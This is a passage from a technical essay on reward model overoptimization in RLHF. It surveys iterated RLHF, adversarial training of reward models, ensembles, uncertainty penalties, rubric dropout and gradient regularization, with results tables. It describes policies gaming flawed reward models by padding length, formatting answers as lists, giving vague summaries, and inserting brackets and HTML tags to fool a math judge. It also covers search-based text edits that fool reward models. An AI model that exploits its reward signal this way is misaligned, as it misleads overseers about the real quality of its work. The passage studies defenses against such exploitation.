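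However, the reward models in that plot differed only in size and data. The rule seems to fail when the labels change, as in the Reddit test of Iterative Data Smoothing, where reward models with similar held-out losses produced very different policies. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies visual reward models for robots, cites a related finding by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret. A policy optimized against an accurate reward model can still fall well short of the best available policy.

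### Comparisons from where the policy goes

If average error is a poor guide, it matters which answers are compared, as well as how many. Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical reason: M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and when the quality of each answer is independent of the others, the comparisons give no information about answers outside that set. A policy therefore can't do better on average than the best answer in the set. Smoothing might keep a policy away from untested answers, but it can't identify the good ones. Real reward models generalize between similar answers, so the limit is less strict in practice.

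Developers can follow the policy by collecting new comparisons of its latest outputs, retraining the reward model and optimizing again, a procedure called iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their fitted curve. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same throughout. Adding up the gains gives

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k),

which is β·d·log k more than a single round over the same distance. Fresh comparisons don't change the α term, so on this account they leave the loss from random noise as it was.

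*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested the procedure on small models, with reward models of 70 million parameters, a policy of 410 million and a gold model of 7 billion. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at large distances.

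Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, but that reward model had four times as much data. A version trained only on the newest round also avoided the collapse, with no more data than the first-round reward model. So the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds, and for most versions the gains had begun to shrink after three.

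### Looking for errors in advance

Adversarial training involves searching for a reward model's errors before the policy runs into them, whereas iterated RLHF corrects them afterward. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Adv-RM, in which they train a separate language model to find answers that the target reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores poorly. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as preferred, add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they search again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

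The procedure needs no new human labels, but it assumes that the answers it finds are bad. Human raters checked this for three leading public reward models and agreed that the answer was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Disagreement between reward models is a more useful signal for this search than for ordinary scoring. In a test with a gold model, disagreement correlated with the gold score at −0.05 on answers from the starting policy and at −0.70 on answers from the search. Disagreement therefore indicates a bad answer mainly when it is extreme.

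Bukharin and colleagues report that policy training could run for three times as many steps before exploitation appeared. In their runs on human preference data, where other AI models judged the answers, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model setting, the best gold score rose only slightly, and most of the benefit was a smaller decline afterward. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the extra robustness didn't require a worse fit.

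Slower movement along the same curve could also explain the longer runs, so only the slightly higher peak is evidence of a better curve.

In these experiments, adding more than about 1,000 of the adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs were too alike and that the reward model overfitted to them. A simpler baseline, which adds random answers to other prompts as comparisons, was also quite effective, though policy training was less stable with it than with Adv-RM.

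### Equal fit, unequal robustness

In Adv-RM, robustness and accuracy improved together, so we can't tell from the results which of the two helped the policy. A later experiment in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) comes closer to separating them. The paper covers search models as well as reward models, since both score text. Its clearest measure of failure is whether a corrupted version of a bad text can outscore a good one.

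During training, the researchers corrupt copies of the texts, for example by making small edits or inserting an irrelevant sentence, and penalize the reward model whenever a copy scores higher than its original. They also train it to rank answers correctly when its internal representation of the words is slightly disturbed. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models without this adversarial training, with it at medium strength, and with it at high strength, then used each to train a policy of the same size. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the policies' answers on about 1,800 prompts.

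| Reward model | Held-out loss | Benchmark accuracy | Policy's wins and losses against the ordinary one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.157 | 66.9% | – |
| Medium strength | 0.154 | 67.8% | 46.1% to 39.9% |
| High strength | 0.158 | 67.1% | 45.8% to 38.9% |

These win rates are for a KL coefficient of 0.02. At 0.01 the margins were about four points, and all four differences from the ordinary reward model were statistically significant.

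The high-strength reward model produced a better policy than the ordinary one, although its held-out loss was 0.001 higher. That difference is small, and among 3-billion-parameter reward models the high-strength version had the lower loss (0.182 against 0.184), so it is safer to treat the two as fitting equally well. Their policies still differed, which is evidence that reward models with equal loss can differ in robustness.

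These results don't make the higher loss an advantage. The medium-strength model had the lowest loss of the three, and its policies were statistically indistinguishable from the high-strength model's. Both adversarial versions also learned that certain corruptions shouldn't raise a score. Stopping a reward model early could also produce a loss of 0.158, but it wouldn't train the model against those corruptions.

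Policies trained with the adversarial reward models drifted less from their starting point, so weaker optimization pressure might instead explain their better results. Tamber and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, a difference in reward scale. With the ordinary reward model, doubling the KL coefficient reduced the policy's average advantage over the untrained model from 0.29 to 0.21, on a judging scale from −2 to 2. If less drift makes the ordinary policy worse, it can't by itself explain why the other policies were better. The same figures suggest that the ordinary policy hadn't yet passed its peak, so the experiment is stronger evidence that adversarial reward models produce better policies under moderate pressure than that they resist collapse.

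Another of their methods trained the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which seems like a natural way to smooth it. This hardly improved robustness. A search over simple text edits eventually fooled the ordinary model in 93.3% of attempts and the paraphrase-trained one in 92.7%, even though the paraphrase-trained model had the lowest held-out loss of the 3-billion-parameter reward models, 0.171.

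### What new data can't cover

Supporters of smoothing can reply that better data is expensive. Zhang and colleagues call fresh human feedback the standard remedy for overoptimization, but an expensive and slow one. Adv-RM avoids the need for fresh human labels but takes more computing time. Bukharin and colleagues put ordinary RLHF at 224 GPU-hours and two-round Adv-RM at 672.

The returns also diminish. If the best attainable gain grows in proportion to √log M, as in the theory of Aouad and colleagues, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Doubling the 300,000 adds less than 3%. (The curves they fitted to measured gains include a constant, so the actual percentages differ.)

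Getting excellent answers from a stronger model is easier than waiting for the policy to produce them. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained naively on these answers may learn superficial features of the stronger model's writing instead of what makes the answers good.

A further objection is that new data protects mainly against failures someone has already found. Adv-RM can miss an error when both of its reward models make it. In experiments by Tamber and colleagues, training a reward model on inserted sentences cut the share of insertions that raised a score from 2.33% to 0.03%. The protection carried over only partly to small edits, which still succeeded in at least 85% of attempts when the search for them was long enough. Even against the model that combined all the main defenses, attacks succeeded in 63% to 97% of attempts, depending on the kind of edit.

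More training data helps, but not reliably. Tamber and colleagues also tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of public reward models trained on 26 million comparisons and, as far as they know, without adversarial training. Simple edits took an average of 347 steps against the 3-billion-parameter version, compared with 98 against their own ordinary reward model of that size, which was trained on far less data. Yet the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model took only 215. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models resisted policy optimization better, but that advantage evidently doesn't extend to every kind of attack.

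Iterative Data Smoothing has an advantage here, because it restrains the scores of thinly tested answers without anyone having to find the failures first.

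## The case for combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores a developer combines into one. Like Iterative Data Smoothing, it doesn't require anyone to find the failures first. Developers hope that separately trained models make mistakes on different answers, so an answer that one model scores too high will usually get an ordinary score from the others.

Reward models trained separately on the same data disagree mainly about answers unlike those in the data. A policy under optimization pressure tends to move toward such answers, and combining the models guards against this. It would not catch the lucky win in the three-arm example, because five models fully trained on the same 1,001 comparisons would all fit that win and rank arm 3 first. If each model had its own random resample of the data, about 37% of them would miss the win, and their disagreement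 would flag arm 3.

### Three ways to combine five scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k. The three usual rules are:

- the mean, m = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- the minimum, min(r₁, …, r_k)
- the mean minus a variance penalty, m − λ·[(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_k − m)²]/k, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Here are five models' scores for three answers to one prompt. Model 1, listed first, has a flaw that the bad answer exploits.

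| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad | 6.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −1.73 |
| Excellent but unusual | 3.5, 0.5, 2.0, 3.0, 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.35 |

Model 1 alone scores the bad answer 5.6 points above the ordinary one. With a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds in favor of the bad answer by about 270. Averaging the models shrinks the gap to 0.4 and the factor to 1.5, but the bad answer still scores higher. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank it last. However, the minimum also ranks the excellent answer below the ordinary one, because one model happened to score it low.

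Averaging is a form of smoothing, since it shrinks the score gaps that the models disagree about and keeps those they agree on. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for noisy scores, half of the proxy gain would be real if a single model's noise had the same variance as true quality. Averaging five models with independent noise would cut the noise variance to a fifth and raise the real share to 1/(1 + 1/5), or 83%. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all five models share.

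Subtracting points when the reward models disagree is pessimism rather than smoothing. It lowers the score of any answer they disagree about, good or bad, and it can widen the gaps between scores as well as narrow them. Studies of ensembles often test smoothing and pessimism together, so it takes some care to tell which one helped.

Bradley-Terry training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. If one of five models scores every answer to a prompt far below the others, the minimum always comes from that model, and the ensemble is no better than a single reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which keeps the scores of each pair centered near zero.

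### Same data, different seeds

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. The models differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Each model trained for five epochs rather than the usual one, so the ensembles' benefits didn't come from underfitting their members.

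Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score over that of the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, in best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. Every method used the same n, so weaker optimization pressure can't explain these gains.

With noisy labels, the gold score still fell at high n under the plain mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. The practical difference was small. At n = 12,500, the answer chosen by the mean beat a single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the answer chosen by the minimum, so averaging accounts for nearly all of the best-of-n gain at this size.

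The results were different with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. In this comparison, which is close to a fair test, improving the score produced a better policy than holding back a policy trained on one reward model.

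The win rates for the smallest and largest reward models, trained with noisy labels, show how much pessimism added. Each win rate is the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer scored higher than a single model's under the gold model.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
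| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The mean alone provides most of the advantage over 50% in best-of-n, but less than half of it in PPO. This is probably because best-of-n only chooses among answers the original policy would write, whereas PPO changes the policy and can steer it toward whatever one faulty model overrates. Consistent with this explanation, the variance of the five scores under noisy labels grew about 2.5-fold while PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty.

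The experiment also showed that a lower validation loss doesn't guarantee robustness. Among five reward models that differed only in their seeds, Coste and colleagues found that the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The losses were close together, so this is better evidence that small differences in loss reveal little about robustness than that a worse fit helps.

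### Different pretraining, different errors

Reward models that start from the same pretrained network have a lot in common even before they are trained on any comparisons. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task, and repeated this at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The comparisons came from human annotators who had judged summaries of Reddit posts and answers in helpful dialogues.

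Ordinary accuracy tests barely distinguished the 25 models. On the Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed more when they were used to choose among many answers. Using one model to select the best of 64 summaries raised that model's score by 2.21 points over a random summary. The same picks gained 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. About 11% of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the fine-tuning run, and about 24% to the pretraining and fine-tuning together.

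Ensembles with five pretraining seeds therefore did better than ensembles with five fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-64 on the summarization task, the chosen summary beat the one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean over fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with the mean over pretraining seeds. The minimum over pretraining seeds gave 88.3%. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although more conservative rules did slightly better for smaller models on summarization.

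Their reinforcement learning results on dialogue show the effect of rising pressure. They trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient, and a larger reward model scored the results. These are the scores for ensembles of the smallest reward models:

| Reward model | KL 0.1 | KL 0.05 | KL 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
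| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

All four setups eventually overoptimize, but the ensemble with different pretraining loses the least. Penalizing disagreement made that ensemble worse at every coefficient in the table, so its advantage came from averaging over more varied models.

The larger reward model used for scoring was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller models, so it may have shared their errors. A second evaluation, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 not trained on those comparisons, showed more exploitation, with win rates falling for some policies as the KL divergence grew.

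Varying the pretraining is also expensive. An ensemble with five pretraining seeds requires five pretraining runs, whereas Coste and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model five times.

### Exploits that every rule missed

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the policies had learned to write. They used 770-million-parameter reward models and compared ensembles that averaged over five pretraining seeds with the individual members.

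In the helpful dialogues, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers had this format, and it was equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original became about twice as long. In a third task, which rewarded summaries for being consistent with a news article, the policies learned to write short, vague summaries that left out numbers and so had fewer chances to be wrong.

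Pessimism can't catch exploits like these, because the models all give them similarly high scores. If a bad answer gets scores of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, its mean is 3.0, its minimum is 2.8, and its penalized score is 2.99. The bad answer beats every answer in the earlier example under all three rules.

Reward models may come to share an error because they learn it from the same data. In the human data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so every reward model could learn that longer is better. The policy then wrote summaries far longer than typical examples, and all five models extended the preference for length to them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that disagreement within an ensemble measures uncertainty well for close decisions but understates it far from the training data.

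Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n, and in PPO with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce exploitation without eliminating it. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models, but they disagree about how much exploitation remains. Three differences between their experiments are relevant to this disagreement.

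The source of the labels probably matters most. Coste and colleagues' labels came from the gold model, so if that model scores long answers too highly, a policy that writes too much doesn't count as exploiting anything in their experiment. Their wrong labels were flipped at random, which doesn't favor any particular kind of answer. Human comparisons, however, can contain consistent biases that every member of an ensemble learns.

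Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy for longer, using 20,000 steps, close to convergence, while Coste and colleagues mostly used 3,000. But Coste and colleagues ran some policies for 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain the different conclusions.

Finally, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for particular habits in the policies' writing, which a gold score can miss. Coste and colleagues did print some sample answers, and they considered those from the conservative ensembles strong. One of those answers places Seattle's airport about 70 miles east of the city, though it is actually to the south and much closer. The single-model policy's answer was obviously worse as prose, since it repeated over and over that the airport is a hub for a variety of airlines.

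### Cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every answer five times. Several methods are meant to provide the benefit of an ensemble with the compute of one or two models.

Weight averaging, introduced for reward models as WARM in 2024, averages the models' parameters instead of their scores. If a score changes almost linearly between the models' parameter settings, the model with averaged parameters gives nearly the average score:

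r(average of θ₁, …, θ_k) ≈ average of r(θ₁), …, r(θ_k).

Weight averaging usually requires models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, because independently pretrained networks can store similar features in different places. This makes it hard to combine with the kind of diversity that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports that WARM outperformed traditional ensembles while needing less computation to score answers. WARM doesn't penalize disagreement, so any benefit comes from averaging.

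Other methods keep several scores but share most of the network. Each member has its own final layer on a common backbone, or its own small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. In the comparison that Yang, Robeyns and colleagues cite, ensembles of LoRA adapters did about as well as full ensembles in best-of-n, but ensembles of final layers helped little. That fits the pretraining results, since models that share nearly all their features are likely to share their mistakes.

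In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train varied "experts" inside a single network and then merge them. They copy certain layers of a language model to make eight experts. One is always active, with a weight of 0.75, and a router chooses two to six of the other seven for each token. After training on human comparisons, they average the experts' parameters to recover a network of the original size. Scoring then takes no longer than with an ordinary reward model, whereas their four-model ensemble took 4.04 times as long. Training takes about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary reward model and four for the ensemble.

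They trained 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, optimized policies against them with PPO, and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the policies' answers. The policy from the merged model with six active experts won 22.0% of comparisons with the policy from a plain mean of four models and lost 17.6%; the rest were ties. It won 28.3% and lost 11.5% against the policy from the minimum, and won 23.9% and lost 13.7% against the policy from the variance penalty. The plain mean thus did best of the three ensembles against the merged model, which again suggests that averaging helped more than pessimism. With four active experts, the merged model's policy won 11.8% of comparisons with the plain mean's policy and lost 17.1%.

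The comparison with an ordinary reward model is less impressive than it looks, because that baseline picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of helpful dialogues, which is worse than chance.

Merging the experts by averaging their parameters didn't prevent overoptimization either. Fu and Xue found that with six experts merged, the gold score declined after its peak. With the same experts unmerged, the highest gold score was lower, but the score generally kept rising. Merging made the reward model faster, but in this case it doesn't seem to have made it more robust.

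### Measuring uncertainty in one model

If the useful part of an ensemble is its warning about uncertain scores, a single reward model might be able to supply that warning itself. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues do this with a Laplace approximation. Ordinary training finds one best setting of the weights. The approximation estimates how far each weight could move from that setting without fitting the comparisons much worse, and summarizes the result in a covariance matrix Σ. If g is the gradient of an answer's score with respect to the weights, the variance of the score is

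Λ = gᵀΣg.

This variance, Λ, is large when the score r depends on weights that the data don't determine. The policy receives r − kΛ or r − k√Λ, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

In a best-of-n test with a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score under the ordinary reward model fell at large n, and the penalty improved it considerably. Because r is exactly the ordinary reward model's score, with no averaging, the whole improvement must come from pessimism.

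An ensemble without the penalty also beat the single model by a wide margin, and adding the penalty improved it further. The penalty uses each member's own Λ and ignores disagreement between the members, so averaging and pessimism were separate sources of improvement. The results cover only best-of-n, although the paper's conclusion also claims a gain in reinforcement learning.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a reward model that gives each answer a normal distribution of scores, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that answer a beats answer b is the average of σ(z), where z is normally distributed with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance s(a)² + s(b)². Averaging pulls the prediction toward 50%. If the means are 2.2 apart and the combined standard deviation is 2, the predicted probability is about 80%, compared with 90% if the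 standard deviation were zero. During training, s tends to shrink for pairs the model ranks correctly and grow for pairs it gets wrong.

Policy training subtracts λu from the mean score, where u measures how much the answer's distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers. Overlap is used because a given s matters less when the means are far apart. However, an exploit with an extremely high mean and a small s overlaps with almost nothing, so it escapes the penalty.

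They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and used each one to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO. GPT-4o mini compared each policy's answers with answers from GPT-4o. The "multi-head" model in this table has several scoring layers on one backbone and gives extra weight to the lowest score.

| Reward model | Steps to peak | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
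| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean of five minus variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Multi-head | 832 | 40.7% |
| Probabilistic | 960 | 54.7% |

Averaging five models delayed the peak by 40% but didn't raise it, even though the averaged model was more accurate on RewardBench (84.8%, against 82.9% for a single model). Slower movement along the same curve would also delay the peak without raising it. Only the probabilistic model produced a clearly better policy.

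Sun and colleagues also varied the penalty's strength, λ. With λ = 0, the probabilistic model did about as well as the ordinary one, so training with softer predicted probabilities achieved little without the penalty. The best results came at λ = 10, and at λ = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Scoring each answer with a random draw from its distribution, instead of subtracting a penalty, produced a worse policy.

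### Hiding part of the rubric

Ensembles and single-model penalties give the policy one fixed score to optimize. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead scores answers with rubrics of weighted criteria and changes the score by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The method applies the same criteria to all answers in a group, so their scores remain comparable.

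Suppose one answer leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. Under the full rubric, both lead by four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both lead by two on average, but the first answer's lead is always either zero or four. Its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for the second answer. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organized", therefore gets a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many ways.

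Before GRPO rescales the leads within each group, dropout only multiplies every lead by the same factor in expectation. Any benefit must therefore come mainly from the added noise rather than from averaging or pessimism, although Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, which average about 30 and 27 criteria. GPT-4o mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on separate benchmarks with different rubrics. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. This table gives the stronger judge's scores for that model size:

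| Criteria left out | Medical peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout only slightly changed the peak and mostly slowed the decline after it. The policies still scored about as well on the full training rubric as they did without dropout, so it hadn't simply slowed their learning. They also did better at equal levels of exploitation. When the training judge wrongly credited 40% of the medical criteria, the stronger judge's score was 31.3% with half the criteria left out and 28.5% with none left out.

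In the medical runs, dropout of 20% to 50% of the criteria helped at least slightly, but dropout of 60% lowered the late score by half a point, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. The opposite strategy, giving more weight to the criteria on which answers in a group differed most, lowered the late score by 1.2 points.

Many rubrics state the same requirement several times in different words. If three criteria all reward clear organization and ordinary dropout leaves each one out independently half the time, it leaves out all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole. In the reported comparisons, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points on the medical benchmark and 1.5 to 2.2 on the science one.

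The medical gains are uncertain, however, because almost every setting had only one training run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria left out, which Yang, Guo and colleagues trained twice. Its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. This 3.1-point spread is larger than any medical gain in the averages over steps 400–600. Variation between runs also affects Block Dropout's largest gain, 2.8 points, which comes from comparing its later run with that of ordinary dropout. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points. The science gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model are much harder to attribute to chance.

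## The case for a flatter reward landscape

Averaging and pessimism correct an answer's score using scores from other reward models. Another approach compares the answer with slightly different versions of it. A good answer should stay good when a few words change, but an answer that scores well because of a stray bracket may lose its high score when the bracket moves. If most exploits sit on such narrow peaks, training should favor broad regions where all the answers score well.

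Suppose that answers lie along a line and the judge's scores form two bell-shaped bumps on it. Good answers form a hill of height 1 and width 1, and an exploit forms a spike of height 2 and width 0.1. (Widths are standard deviations.) If a policy centers on a bump of height h and width w, and its answers vary with standard deviation s, its average score is

h·w/√(w² + s²).

At s = 0.3, the hill gives 0.96 and the spike 0.63, so training favors the hill. But the policy can learn to vary its answers less, and if s falls to 0.05, the spike gives 1.79 and the hill only 1.00. Flattening methods try to keep the hill ahead by testing the policy against disturbances that don't shrink during training.

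### Small edits, large changes in score

Reward models for text have sudden drops in score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which of two answers is better. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every preferred answer puts its result in a LaTeX box, and every rejected answer puts it under a plain header. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

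A flaw in a reward model can make the reward drop sharply from one answer to another, yet leave it nearly flat across small changes to the policy's weights. For example, a policy that has learned to box every result will probably still do so after its weights change slightly. It therefore matters whether a method flattens the reward across answers or across policy weights.

### Penalizing steep slopes

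*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* flattens the score across the policy's weights and leaves the judge unchanged. If J is the policy's average score, training maximizes

J − γ·‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the weights moves the score a lot. At the exact top of any peak the gradient is zero, so the penalty can't tell a spike from a hill there. It has to work on the way up, by making steep climbs less attractive.

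In practice, each training step computes the gradient g₁ of the loss −J, shifts the weights by ε·g₁ toward slightly lower scores, and computes a second gradient g₂ there using the same answers. The update follows

g₁ + (γ/ε)·(g₂ − g₁).

When γ = ε, as in the team's mathematics experiments, this is g₂, the gradient for a slightly worse policy. The penalty adds little time to training. In one setup, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while the penalty lengthened the weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

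### From flat weights to accurate scores

The paper also gives a mathematical argument that a policy at a flat maximum encounters fewer of the judge's errors. It treats an answer as a point in continuous space and assumes a Gaussian policy, whose answers are a mean answer plus random variation Z of fixed spread. Changing the weights moves the mean answer. If no small weight change lowers the average score by more than c, neither does shifting the mean answer by up to some distance D.

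The next assumption is that the judge's score is smooth, so its slope changes by at most b per unit of distance. The slope at the mean answer is then at most

G = c/D + bD/2 + b·E‖Z‖.

If two answers within distance δ of each other have scores that differ by more than K, at least one of them must lie farther than (K/δ − G)/b from the mean. This is unlikely when (K/δ − G)/b is large. A flatter maximum has a smaller c, which lowers G and makes such pairs rarer.

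The last assumption is that true quality is Lipschitz, meaning that it can differ by at most L·δ between answers within distance δ. If K is larger than L·δ, the judge must be wrong about every such pair. Its Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds the lowest possible value by at least

2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P,

where P is the share of such pairs among the policy's answers. With K = 2.2, Lδ = 0.4 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.018.

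The proof shows that steep pairs imply errors, but the team acknowledges that it doesn't rule out regions that are flat and wrong. The guarantee is also weakest where it would be most useful, for judges with very narrow peaks. These judges have a large b, which raises G and shrinks the safe distance, possibly to zero.

The assumptions fit text poorly. Words are discrete, and there is no obvious distance between two answers. The team suggests measuring distance by meaning, but two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ by only one digit when one is right and the other is wrong. Fixing the policy's spread also excludes the earlier case in which the policy learned to vary less and the spike won.

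### Tests on language models

The team first tested reference resets, an indirect way of finding flat regions. The KL penalty measures drift from a recent copy of the policy, which the trainer updates at fixed intervals, instead of from the original policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 62.2% to 78.1%, but barely changed that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy (82.5% and 82.0%).

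Resetting the reference policy worked better than lowering the KL coefficient, whether to a smaller fixed value or gradually, to β/i in round i. If every round runs to convergence, the first ends at a policy proportional to π_ref·e^(r/β) and the second at π_ref·e^(2r/β), so i rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with coefficient β/i. Something about the path of training therefore mattered, though this doesn't prove it was flatness.

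In a run with resets, the gradient's size, the sharpness of the policy's score and the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers all fell late in each round, but this might be simply because training was converging. Better evidence is that a strong gradient penalty pushed the reward model's loss below its starting value, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did.

The team then tested the explicit penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano both labeled the training comparisons and judged the results. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy, the win rate was 44.2% without regularization, 49.2% with resets, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. For the two smaller policies, gradient regularization beat the next best method by only 1.1 and 1.6 points.

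Three full runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment produced reward models of different accuracy. Gradient regularization had a clear lead with the weaker reward models, while resets did slightly better with the strongest one. The narrow-peak hypothesis predicts this pattern if better reward models have fewer false peaks, but three reward models are too few to establish a trend.

The clearest exploitation appeared on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that saw the correct solution and rated each answer from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the policy learned to fool it with excess brackets and new HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the exploitation began. The table gives test accuracy for two policy sizes, trained with either this judge or a fixed rule that checks the final answer:

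| Training | Model judge, 0.5B | Model judge, 1.5B | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularization beat the next best method by 12 to 17 points with the model judge, but by only 3 to 4 points with the rule. Most of its advantage therefore came from resisting a flawed judge. The policies still ended 8 to 15 points below those trained with the rule, so much of the damage from the judge's errors remained despite flattening. These runs used an untuned KL coefficient, so they may understate how well the KL penalty can work.

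The smaller gain with the rule suggests that flatness also helps for reasons unrelated to exploitation. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) studied a related method with automatically checked answers, where exploitation wasn't the concern. Ordinary training concentrates on solutions the policy already finds often, whereas their method kept more of the rare correct ones. This raised the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts while preserving single-attempt accuracy.

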